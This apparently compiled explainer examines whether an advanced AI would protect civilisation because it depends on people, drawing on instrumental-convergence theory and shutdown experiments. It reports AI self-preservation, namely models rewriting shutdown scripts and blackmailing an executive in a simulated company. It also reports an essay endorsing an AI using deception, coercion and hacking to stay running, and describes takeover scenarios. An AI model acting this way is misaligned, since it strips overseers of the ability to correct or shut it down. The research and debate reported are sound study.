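# Would an advanced AI protect human civilisation for its own sake? Long-range AI strategies and the shared-interest assumption

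## What is the argument that an advanced AI would protect civilisation for its own sake?

According to the shared-interest argument, an artificial intelligence powerful enough to endanger humanity would instead protect human civilisation, because the AI could not survive without it. An AI runs on electricity, chips and repairs that people supply. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could cut off all three, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have a selfish reason to prevent both. The argument is one position in a wider debate about whether a capable AI with lasting goals would guard its own existence, gather resources and spread beyond Earth over years, centuries or longer, and what would happen to people meanwhile.

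### Goals, misalignment and takeover

Writers in this debate say that an AI has a goal, or wants something, when its behaviour keeps steering towards the same outcome as circumstances change. They use these words without claiming anything about feelings. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns against building superhuman AI, uses drivers as an example. They have many different destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel at some point, though hardly any want fuel for its own sake.

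The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, set out two theses about the goals of intelligent agents (Bostrom, 2012). The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about something that people find pointless. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, much as drivers with different destinations all need petrol.

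A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner bought to clean floors might learn to avoid dusty rooms so that its dirt sensor doesn't go off. It has no ill will toward its owner. Similarly, *If Anyone Builds It* attributes the larger worry about misaligned AI to indifference, not malice.

A *superintelligence* would far exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. A chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster, but it can only play chess. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in engineering, law, persuasion and military planning as well.

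*Takeover* means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control over the world's future against human wishes. People might still live in comfort afterwards, but they would no longer decide what happens to the world. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* discusses a version in which AI defeats all of human civilisation. *Loss of control* is a weaker notion. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses the term for cases where people cannot reliably steer, constrain or shut off an autonomous AI system. A single program could meet that definition while controlling very little.

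### An old argument and its modern form

The idea that machines would treat people well because machines need people is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, proposed it in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter published in June 1863 in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler expected machines to surpass people over the ages, and people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would still treat people well, since they would need human hands to feed and repair them, build their successors and reuse their remains. "Our interests are inseparable from theirs", he wrote. He thought this dependence would be complete until machines could reproduce by themselves, which seemed to him very remote. The prospect did not comfort him, and he ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

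In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) take Butler's conjecture as the starting point for an evolutionary model. In the model, dependence can favour AI behaviour that helps people, but only under certain conditions and perhaps only for a time.

The modern form of the argument began as a reply to the usual view that instrumental convergence is a reason for alarm. In one standard thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to solve a hard mathematical problem seizes the world's resources to build more computers, without regard for anyone in the way. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, accepts the thesis but draws the opposite conclusion.

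The essay starts with an AI that values only learning and growing. It prefers states of the world in which it has more knowledge and capability, and gives no weight to happiness, morality or altruism. Such an AI would read whatever it could, upgrade its hardware and software, and build new tools. It would also guard itself against shutdown, hacking and rivals, because it can't learn while switched off, so survival becomes an instrumental goal. The essayist grants that this AI could be dangerous to anyone who threatened it or stood in its way.

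The essayist then supposes that the AI is superhuman. It might try to dominate or eliminate every other agent, or it might cooperate. The essayist argues that it would cooperate because it would notice that it lives in symbiosis with people. It needs them for electricity and electronic components. It also needs them as a source of information, variety, invention, feedback and challenges, because an AI will learn more in a diverse world than in a uniform one. Human survival and well-being would therefore become instrumental goals too, which the AI would pursue without caring about people for their own sake. It would act to stop nuclear proliferation and gain-of-function research (laboratory work that gives viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily), and it would contain or cure any engineered virus that got loose.

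The essayist openly includes manipulation, deception, coercion, sabotage and hacking among the AI's methods, alongside education and negotiation. The AI might ignore privacy laws that conflicted with its survival, and the people it restricted might not understand why. The essayist offers livestock farming as a model for the relationship between the AI and humans. Humans need protein, so they breed and feed cows, pigs and chickens, which no longer have to forage and have multiplied as a result.

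*The AI apocalypse myth*, an earlier post by the same writer, puts the argument more bluntly. It says that AIs that exterminated humanity would be committing "mass suicide", because the electricity would stop. It argues that AIs need people to survive but people don't need AIs, and that a rational AI would know this. It adds that an AI that set out to kill everyone would have to fight the majority of AIs, which would prefer to go on existing. According to the research group AI Impacts, if everyone on Earth died today, power plants and the supply of spare parts and new chips would fail, and the AI would probably fail with them.

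Other writers reach a similar conclusion from only one of these needs. *AI Needs Us?* argues from information alone. A superintelligence could model routine human behaviour well enough, but not rare events or small, unpredictable innovations, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep people around to observe. Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, argues from labour, since people already build the server farms, expand the power supply and mine the rare earths, all cheaply. More generally, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* lists mutualism, in which each side provides something of value to the other, among the non-catastrophic ways that people and a powerful AI might come to coexist.

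*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, identifies six chains of reasoning, from five speakers, for a related claim, that a superintelligent AI would solve the threats to humanity's existence. Part of that reasoning is that the AI could find and neutralise dangers that people cannot handle. But an AI might be able to do this without wanting to. The shared-interest argument differs because it gives the AI a motive that does not require it to be kind.

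### The four premises

Set out in order, the argument has four premises:

1. The AI has lasting goals that require its survival.
2. Its survival depends on human civilisation.
3. The dependence lasts, or is too costly to end.
4. Protecting what it depends on means keeping people safe and free.

If all four premises are true, the AI has a reason of its own to keep civilisation stable, with its people safe and in charge of their own affairs. The premises concern only the AI's motive. The essayist stipulates that the AI is superhuman and therefore able to prevent wars and pandemics.

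The essay states premises 1 and 2 explicitly but leaves 3 and 4 mostly implicit. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth* identified both implicit premises, objecting that the post moves from the fact that people support AI now to the claim that AI must have their support. The commenter also objected that the post assumes no future in which people are still around to serve AI could count as a catastrophe, even one in which they live as slaves or livestock.

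The conclusion needs all four premises. Without a lasting goal, for example, an AI that depends on civilisation would have no motive to protect it. A program that translates restaurant menus depends on the power grid as completely as any AI could, and may do so for as long as it exists. But if it aims only to translate the menu in front of it, a coming blackout gives it no reason to act.

An AI with lasting goals might also have its own solar panels, repair robots and chip factory. Even if it strongly wanted to survive, a war that ruined every city but spared its factory would leave it with everything it needed. Its wish to survive would therefore give it no reason to preserve peace among humans.

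Premise 3 matters because an AI's reason to protect people can stop applying. Another commenter on the same post pointed to Uber, which needed human drivers to make money but tried to develop driverless cars anyway. An AI in Uber's position would look after people during its *period of dependence*, the time in which it still needs them to keep it running, but might spend that time building their replacements. The essayist conceded that AIs will one day no longer need humans, much as a child outgrows its parents, but replied that robotics would take a long time and that an intelligent child does not normally murder its parents. The first reply depends on estimates about robots, factories and supply chains. The second abandons the shared-interest argument, since it appeals to what the AI would feel or value once it no longer needed people.

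The remaining premise, premise 4, links protecting a thing to treating it well. A dairy farmer depends on a herd, expects to keep depending on it, and protects it from wolves and disease. That protection doesn't make the cows free, and the farmer sends individual cows to slaughter when their milk runs low. Without premise 4, the most that follows is that an AI would maintain whatever part of human life it needed.

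### Three meanings of stability

The argument therefore depends largely on what "keeping civilisation stable" means, and the phrase covers at least three conditions. The first is *working infrastructure*, which includes power stations, factories, transport and the trade that connects them. The second is *freedom from catastrophe*, where no nuclear war, engineered pandemic or comparable disaster destroys society. The third is *people's safety and self-government*, where individuals are secure from harm and humans together decide how they live.

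Researchers who study AI risk make similar distinctions between the ways things could go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment as different outcomes. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, counts as existential risks both a drastic fall in population over thousands of years and a future in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. The second could happen even in a peaceful world with plenty of food and electricity.

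Suppose an AI runs every country's electricity grid. It keeps the turbines turning and the chip factories supplied because it needs both. It has locked away the nuclear arsenals and closed every laboratory that could produce a pandemic virus. It also reads all private messages, sends engineers to whichever plants it chooses, cancels any vote that might lead to it being switched off, and leaves people it has no use for without medicine. The infrastructure works and no catastrophe is in sight, but people are neither safe nor self-governing. Everything this AI does serves its survival, and the essayist's list of methods includes deception and coercion.

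In Butler's *Erewhon*, published nine years after his letter, the people who hope that machines will be kind have resigned themselves to a "dishonourable" future. They expect that the machines will "rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through economic reasoning. A misaligned and grasping superintelligence that lives off human output does better to limit what it takes and leave people enough to go on producing, because the less productive they are, the less there is to take. Whether it also has a reason to leave them free depends on how the performance and reliability of enslaved humans would compare with those of free ones, a question raised by a commenter on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*.

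### A hypothetical agent

As far as anyone knows, no AI of the kind described in the argument exists. The closest case so far was in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, all in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat that uncertainty as reassuring. According to Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the episode followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt would, but the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. The International AI Safety Report had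 judged five months before the break-in that existing AI lacked the full set of capabilities needed for a complete loss of control, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* (2026).

According to the shared-interest argument, if an AI had certain goals and needs, it would have reason to act in certain ways. It might still not act on that reason, just as a smoker who wants a long life has a reason to quit but may never do so. An AI might misjudge what it needs, or have goals too inconsistent to form a plan. The argument is unnecessary for an AI that cared about people as a final goal, because it would want to protect them whether or not it needed them. The argument is meant for AIs without that goal, and the essay works through only one example, an AI that wants to learn and grow. How widely the argument applies beyond that example depends on how many other final goals would give an AI a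 reason to stay in existence.

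## Why would very different goals lead an AI to preserve itself and gather resources?

Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, with nearly any goal, would protect themselves, guard their goals against change, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these behaviours *drives*, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word can mislead because it suggests an inner urge, as Bostrom noted in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want.

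Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot. He used it in a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot's only goal is to play chess, and nobody has programmed it to value its own existence.

### Staying switched on

A robot that chooses actions by how much chess will follow from them will avoid any action that lets a person reach its off switch, because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained this to friends.

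The reasoning uses several assumptions. The robot must want to play future games of chess, not only to finish the current one. It must be able to predict that the switch would end its play, and must choose its actions by their predicted results. It must also have no other goal that outweighs the lost games.

Bostrom's version makes the assumption about time explicit by starting with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". If the agent still exists later, it can often make that goal more likely to be achieved, so it has a reason to preserve itself. Bostrom claims this for a fairly wide range of conditions, but not for all. For example, if the robot's goal were for excellent chess to be played, no matter who plays it, and its owner planned to replace it with a stronger machine, the robot would have a reason to let the owner switch it off.

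Survival is also harder to define for software than for a robot. A program that can copy itself or move between computers has little reason to preserve any particular copy. Bostrom suggests that for such agents, the continuation of their goals could be a key part of survival. Premise 1 of the shared-interest argument (that the AI has lasting goals that require its survival) therefore needs a loose reading. The AI needs some system to keep pursuing its goals, but not necessarily the one running today.

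### Keeping the same goals

Suppose the owner wants the robot to play checkers as well. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) says the robot would resist, because checkers would take time away from chess. The robot judges the change by its present standards, even though it might do very well by its new ones.

Omohundro describes an agent's goals with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. In his talk he imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. It would then work against everything it had previously wanted. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to prevent the change. This reasoning applies only to final goals, since an agent will often need to revise its instrumental goals when it learns something new.

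An agent may sometimes have reason to change even its final goals. Omohundro described an agent that makes itself want revenge on anyone who harms it, even when revenge sets back its other goals, and then shows potential attackers that it has done so. The new goal could deter attacks and so serve the agent's original goals. Bostrom gives a gentler example, in which an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will risk making deals with it. He also notes that people sometimes change their values knowingly. Someone who doesn't much like children might decide to have a child, expecting to love that child for its own sake.

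### Self-improvement

A better search algorithm would help the chess robot in every later game, so Omohundro expects the robot to look for one. He thinks a capable system would treat any barrier to changing itself as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to editing its own code, for instance, it might build another program to do the work.

Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies in their preferences. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, spending money on every leg. Other agents could exploit such preferences, so a system that examined itself would have a reason to correct them. A theorem in economics implies that an agent with no exploitable inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising the probability-weighted average of some utility function. He thinks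 self-improving systems would come closer and closer to behaving this way.

Bostrom is more cautious about this step, because self-improvement is useful only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. An agent that never meets anyone who could exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to know much itself. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom expects the incentive to self-improve to be very strong in the special case of an agent with fairly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

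### Gathering resources

Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal. The chess robot could use more computers to search more deeply, and Omohundro points out that nothing in its goal would make it care whom it hurt to get them.

Bostrom doubts that an AI with a modest goal would stop gathering resources once it had enough to achieve it. He imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them, count them again, and then build better instruments for checking. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but even a tiny gain is a reason to continue if the AI can get resources without giving anything up and has no better use for them. Similarly, an AI that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences around it.

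These examples assume that resources are easy to obtain. An AI might not find expansion worthwhile if it lacked the technology to gather or use resources, or if rivals had already claimed everything within reach.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument about resources into a mathematical model in 2015. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them to maximise their total value. If the agent doesn't care about a region's condition, it loses nothing by draining that region, and it strictly prefers to do so when it can use the resources better elsewhere. The result therefore depends on what the agent values. If it cared about the people living in a region, draining that region would lower the region's value to the agent.

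The convergence argument supports premise 1 of the shared-interest argument, but it also implies that an AI would have a motive to end its dependence on people. This is a problem for premise 3, that the dependence will last. Power stations, chip factories and repair robots are resources too, so an AI with the incentives that Omohundro and Bostrom describe would have a reason to acquire its own, and each one it acquired would make it less dependent on people.

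### A theorem about "most" goals

Omohundro and Bostrom argue from examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove something more general in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use *Markov decision processes*, which are simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A *reward function* assigns each state a numerical reward, and an *optimal policy* is a way of choosing actions that maximises the agent's reward over time.

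A small example shows why shutdown tends to be a poor option in such a world. An agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor, from which it must choose room A, B or C and stay there forever. A patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, because its time in the corridor is brief compared with everything afterwards. So it compares four outcomes: shutdown, room A, room B and room C.

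If we assign four different values to the four outcomes at random, shutdown gets the highest value in six of the 24 possible arrangements. In the other 18, the agent does better by taking the corridor, although the room it wants varies. Shutdown is usually not the best choice because it is only one outcome, while the corridor leads to three. None of the values includes any liking for survival.

Turner and colleagues use this idea to define *power*. Roughly, the power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. As Thorstad sets it out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the definition is:

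Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The number γ lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward by γ for each step it has to wait. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one random reward. The corridor has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three random rewards.

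The theorem starts with any reward function and considers every way of shuffling its values among the states, so it doesn't assume that anyone draws goals at random. Suppose that one action leads to a region that contains, once the states are relabelled, a copy of everything the other action offers, and that the agent can reach each region only through its respective action. Then at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour the action with more options as favour the other. "Most goals" therefore refers to a count of these rearrangements, not an estimate of how many real AI systems would have such goals.

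In some worlds the majority is much larger than half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, raises the guaranteed minimum to three-quarters in a toy world like the one above. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

These larger figures apply to agents that care about the long run. An agent that looked only one step ahead would compare the value of shutdown with that of the corridor and ignore the rooms beyond. Because both values are random, it would choose shutdown half the time.

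The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but doesn't cover gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Trained goals are not shuffled goals

The theorem describes optimal policies, but developers train AI systems, and a trained system may not be optimal for any simple goal. Training is also meant to make some goals much more likely than others. The theorem gives equal weight to a reward function and its shuffled versions, but a developer who rewards a system for accepting shutdown isn't equally likely to end up with a system that pursues each one.

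Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone swapped the values he places on these two outcomes, he would want to rob her. If the list also included blackmail and murder, most ways of reassigning his values among these outcomes would make him a criminal. But a longer list doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. His upbringing and his capacity to learn from it explain why he values what he does, and he thinks training could do something similar for a capable AI.

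His objection makes the theorem much less useful for prediction, though the theorem still holds. Defenders have replied by narrowing the set of goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) summarises a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, which considers only goals compatible with an agent's training. They argue that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. For example, training might determine how an agent values every room it has visited but not how it values a switch it has never seen. Clark notes that the result is analytical, not experimental, and assumes that the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training.

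Thorstad expects broad training to leave fewer such gaps. An AI that learned to open chests in a simple video game may come to value keys for their own sake, but he thinks a language model trained on text about nearly every subject is much less likely to make that mistake. However, training could also strengthen a wish to survive rather than remove it. Fourie (2025) reports in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that safety researchers have warned that if a system's training rewards continued operation, it may appear cooperative while having hidden incentives to resist interruption.

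Thorstad also criticises the method of counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. By this reasoning, one could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

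The four-outcome example has the same weakness. If the agent could choose among three rooms after shutdown, shutdown would be best in half of all cases instead of a quarter. But an agent that has really shut down can't make choices, unlike an agent in Dreamland. Suppose that shutdown leads to one of three states of the world, with equal chances, and the agent can't choose which. By shutting down, it can expect the average of three random values. By staying on, it can get the best of three others. If each of the six values is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown is the better choice in only one case in six. An AI's reason to stay on is therefore more secure if it rests on what the AI could still influence than if it rests on a count of outcomes.

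### Biases and guarantees

In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what an agent would be likely to do if its desires were chosen at random. He concludes that random desires would only bias the agent towards particular choices, making them more likely but not certain. According to Thorstad's 2024 paper, Gallow finds that such an agent would tend to keep its options open, keep its current goals, and leave less of the future to chance.

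Self-preservation is not on the list. Clark quotes Gallow as concluding that we should think the agent no more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would always preserve an AI's options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

Clark's reply starts from a particular goal rather than one selected at random. If an AI has a goal that will take a year of work and someone shuts it down after a month, it achieves less of the goal. This follows from what the goal requires, regardless of how many other possible goals would favour survival. Clark concedes that the reply shows only that the AI has an incentive to avoid shutdown, not how strong the incentive is. It might be too weak to affect anything the AI does.

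The reply also assumes that the AI treats its goal as settled. An AI that was unsure what its goal should be could learn from a person who tried to stop it, so it might prefer to leave that person in control. Clark accepts this exception, provided the AI judges its own uncertainty well and the people supervising it are reasonably rational.

Gallow's conclusion and Clark's reply are compatible. Gallow gives a reason not to assume that an AI will try to survive when nobody knows anything about its goals, while Clark gives a reason to expect at least some incentive to survive when the AI is known to have a goal that requires its continued work. Premise 1 concerns an AI of the kind Clark describes. His reply supports the link from lasting goals to survival, but it cannot show how many AIs would have lasting goals.

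In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but he thinks the claim may have limited value for predicting behaviour. It's often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fortune would give more power to someone who wants to build a hospital, while a talent for languages would give more to someone who wants to live among strangers. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled everything could have both the fortune and the interpreters, so we would have less need to know which it wanted. The argument from convergence is therefore strongest for a superintelligence and weaker for the systems that would come before it.

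### An agent with many goals

The chess robot is easy to predict because it has only one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI could have many goals, some of which conflict with its survival. For example, it might want both to finish its work and to respect people's wishes. Staying on would help it finish its work but could go against those wishes. To predict what the AI will do, one would need to know all its goals and how much weight each has.

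*What power-seeking theorems do not show* gives the example of a person who would find money useful for many of his goals but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something just because it would be useful for a goal.

One reply is to consider all the AI's goals together. Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, proved a theorem about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, make a press less likely, or leave the button alone. The theorem rests on six assumptions, mostly about the consistency of the agent's preferences and plans. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen without a press will reliably act to prevent one, while an agent that prefers what it expects to happen after a press will press the button.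 These preferences can reflect any number of goals, so having many goals doesn't by itself remove the incentive.

But one of the six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it interferes with the button, apart from the results of doing so. Thorstad observes that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption. He also separates what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has made a request. When his dog picks something up on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but drops it when Thorstad asks. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop if someone asks it to.

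These objections weaken predictions of takeover more than they weaken premise 1. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that many kinds of AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Premise 1 requires only that an AI value its survival enough to do something to protect it, such as preventing a war that would destroy its power supply.

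If people's welfare is one of the AI's many goals, the shared-interest argument is unnecessary. Premise 1 better fits a simpler, more indifferent AI, but such an AI also has less to restrain it if it stops depending on people.

### Goals that outlast the task

Real chess programs don't resist being switched off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that they never could, however much computing power they had. A chess program searches only through possible chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. A faster computer would let it examine more of these moves, but disabling the off switch would never be among them.

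This is right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot knows that it runs on a computer in a room, that people can enter the room, and that its games will stop if they turn it off. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. The argument for self-preservation therefore applies only if the AI's goals are about the world and it understands its place in that world.

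How long an AI's goals last also matters. An AI that wanted a forest to stay healthy for a century would have a reason to care about a war 30 years from now, unlike the program that only translates the menu in front of it. Even so, the AI's own survival would matter only if the forest would do worse without it. If a park ranger could look after the trees just as well, the AI could shut down without harming its goal.

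Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity* to describe conditions of this kind. Something is hypothetically necessary if it is required for a certain end, as food is for someone who intends to make a long journey. Similarly, survival and resources are necessary for an AI only if it pursues an end over a long period in a particular environment. Premise 1 therefore requires an AI whose goals concern the world, outlast its present task and depend on its continued work. Whether training gives AI systems such goals is a matter for experiment.

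## Do present AI systems try to preserve themselves or plan far ahead?

In experiments, some current AI systems resist shutdown, mostly when it would stop them from finishing a task. This fits the instrumental convergence thesis, but it is weak evidence for premise 1 of the shared-interest argument, which requires an AI to have goals that outlast the task.

Earlier evidence came from questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger language models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that models expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. But the preferences a model expresses may not affect what it does. More recent experiments give models tools and tasks, and record their actions.

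### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an independent lab, ran a series of shutdown tests in 2025. Each model solved maths problems on a simulated computer and used a command to request the next one. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next request would trigger a shutdown script. To comply with the shutdown, the model had to make the request anyway and leave the remaining problems unsolved.

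In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) reports that in the first trials OpenAI's o3 model disabled or rewrote the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with an explicit one. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

Palisade later tested thirteen models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, meaning that they answered further problems after the warning. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to comply even if it couldn't finish its task, but fell to 2% when Palisade told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others. Chin reports a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under strengthened instructions.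 The difference may be because Palisade varied the position of the instruction as well as its wording.

Thorstad doesn't find the high initial rates surprising, because Palisade had asked the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also notes that the test involved a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance that persisted under clearer wording came from one of the thirteen models.

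Another of Palisade's results looks more like a wish to survive. Chin reports that models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again.

### What clearer instructions changed

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar test that Google DeepMind's interpretability team built to find out why models resisted shutdown. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version and counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately. Under this strict standard, a model failed if it looked through some files before accepting the shutdown.

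| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

The wording that produced full compliance also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped without making the request, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

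When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the maths or save its progress. In 89% of these failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the comments, a team member compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key to the next door will end the game early. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

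These results favour a simpler explanation than a wish to survive, namely that the models had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which mattered more. The version with the replacement is especially informative, because an AI that valued its own survival highly should have been most likely to resist there. However, when the team tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the test, they worked less well than the team's instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore don't rule out a mild preference for survival, which they think this test is too noisy to measure.

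Palisade's researchers largely agree about the motive. They say they never claimed to have found a general wish to survive, and they attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks. According to Chin, they suggest this drive could come from training, because developers reward models on maths and coding problems mainly for the right final answer, which may teach a model to work around obstacles, including instructions.

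A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the result doesn't remove the worry about instrumental convergence. A model might work out that avoiding shutdown would help with its task and still obey, because it currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter added that an AI doesn't need a goal that lasts from one session to the next, because in each session it could work out again that staying on would help with its current task. Another commenter replied that if people can set an AI's goal at the start of each session, they can set limits on it too.

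Their disagreement is about how dangerous such an AI would be. The shared-interest argument depends more on how long the AI's reason to survive would last. An AI that rediscovered the value of survival in every session might resist shutdown each time without having a goal that extended beyond the session.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what it calls *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI acts against the organisation it works for. According to Chin, the researchers gave 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's emails. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless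 the executive cancelled the shutdown. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the AI to achieve its goal, and they had not seen such behaviour in real use. The scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret, a deadline and one obvious way out, so the models may have been acting out the expected plot. However, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it treated it as a test, which counts against that explanation.

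Unfinished work doesn't fully explain the blackmail either. A commenter on the DeepMind post quotes a passage about a version of the test in which the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement system had the same goals as the AI. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the description of the replacement, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

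This is better evidence of self-preservation than the maths test, because the behaviour continued even without a conflict of goals. But the threat was only hours away, and a model could act on it just by sending an email. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a model was trying to preserve itself for centuries or only to avoid the immediate threat.

Training can also reduce this behaviour. Chin reports that in May 2026 Anthropic described training Claude on examples of AI safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original scenario. Anthropic found other problems in high-stakes tests, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin takes these as a sign that the same motive persists in other forms. That seems too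 strong, since helping someone else commit fraud does nothing to protect the AI.

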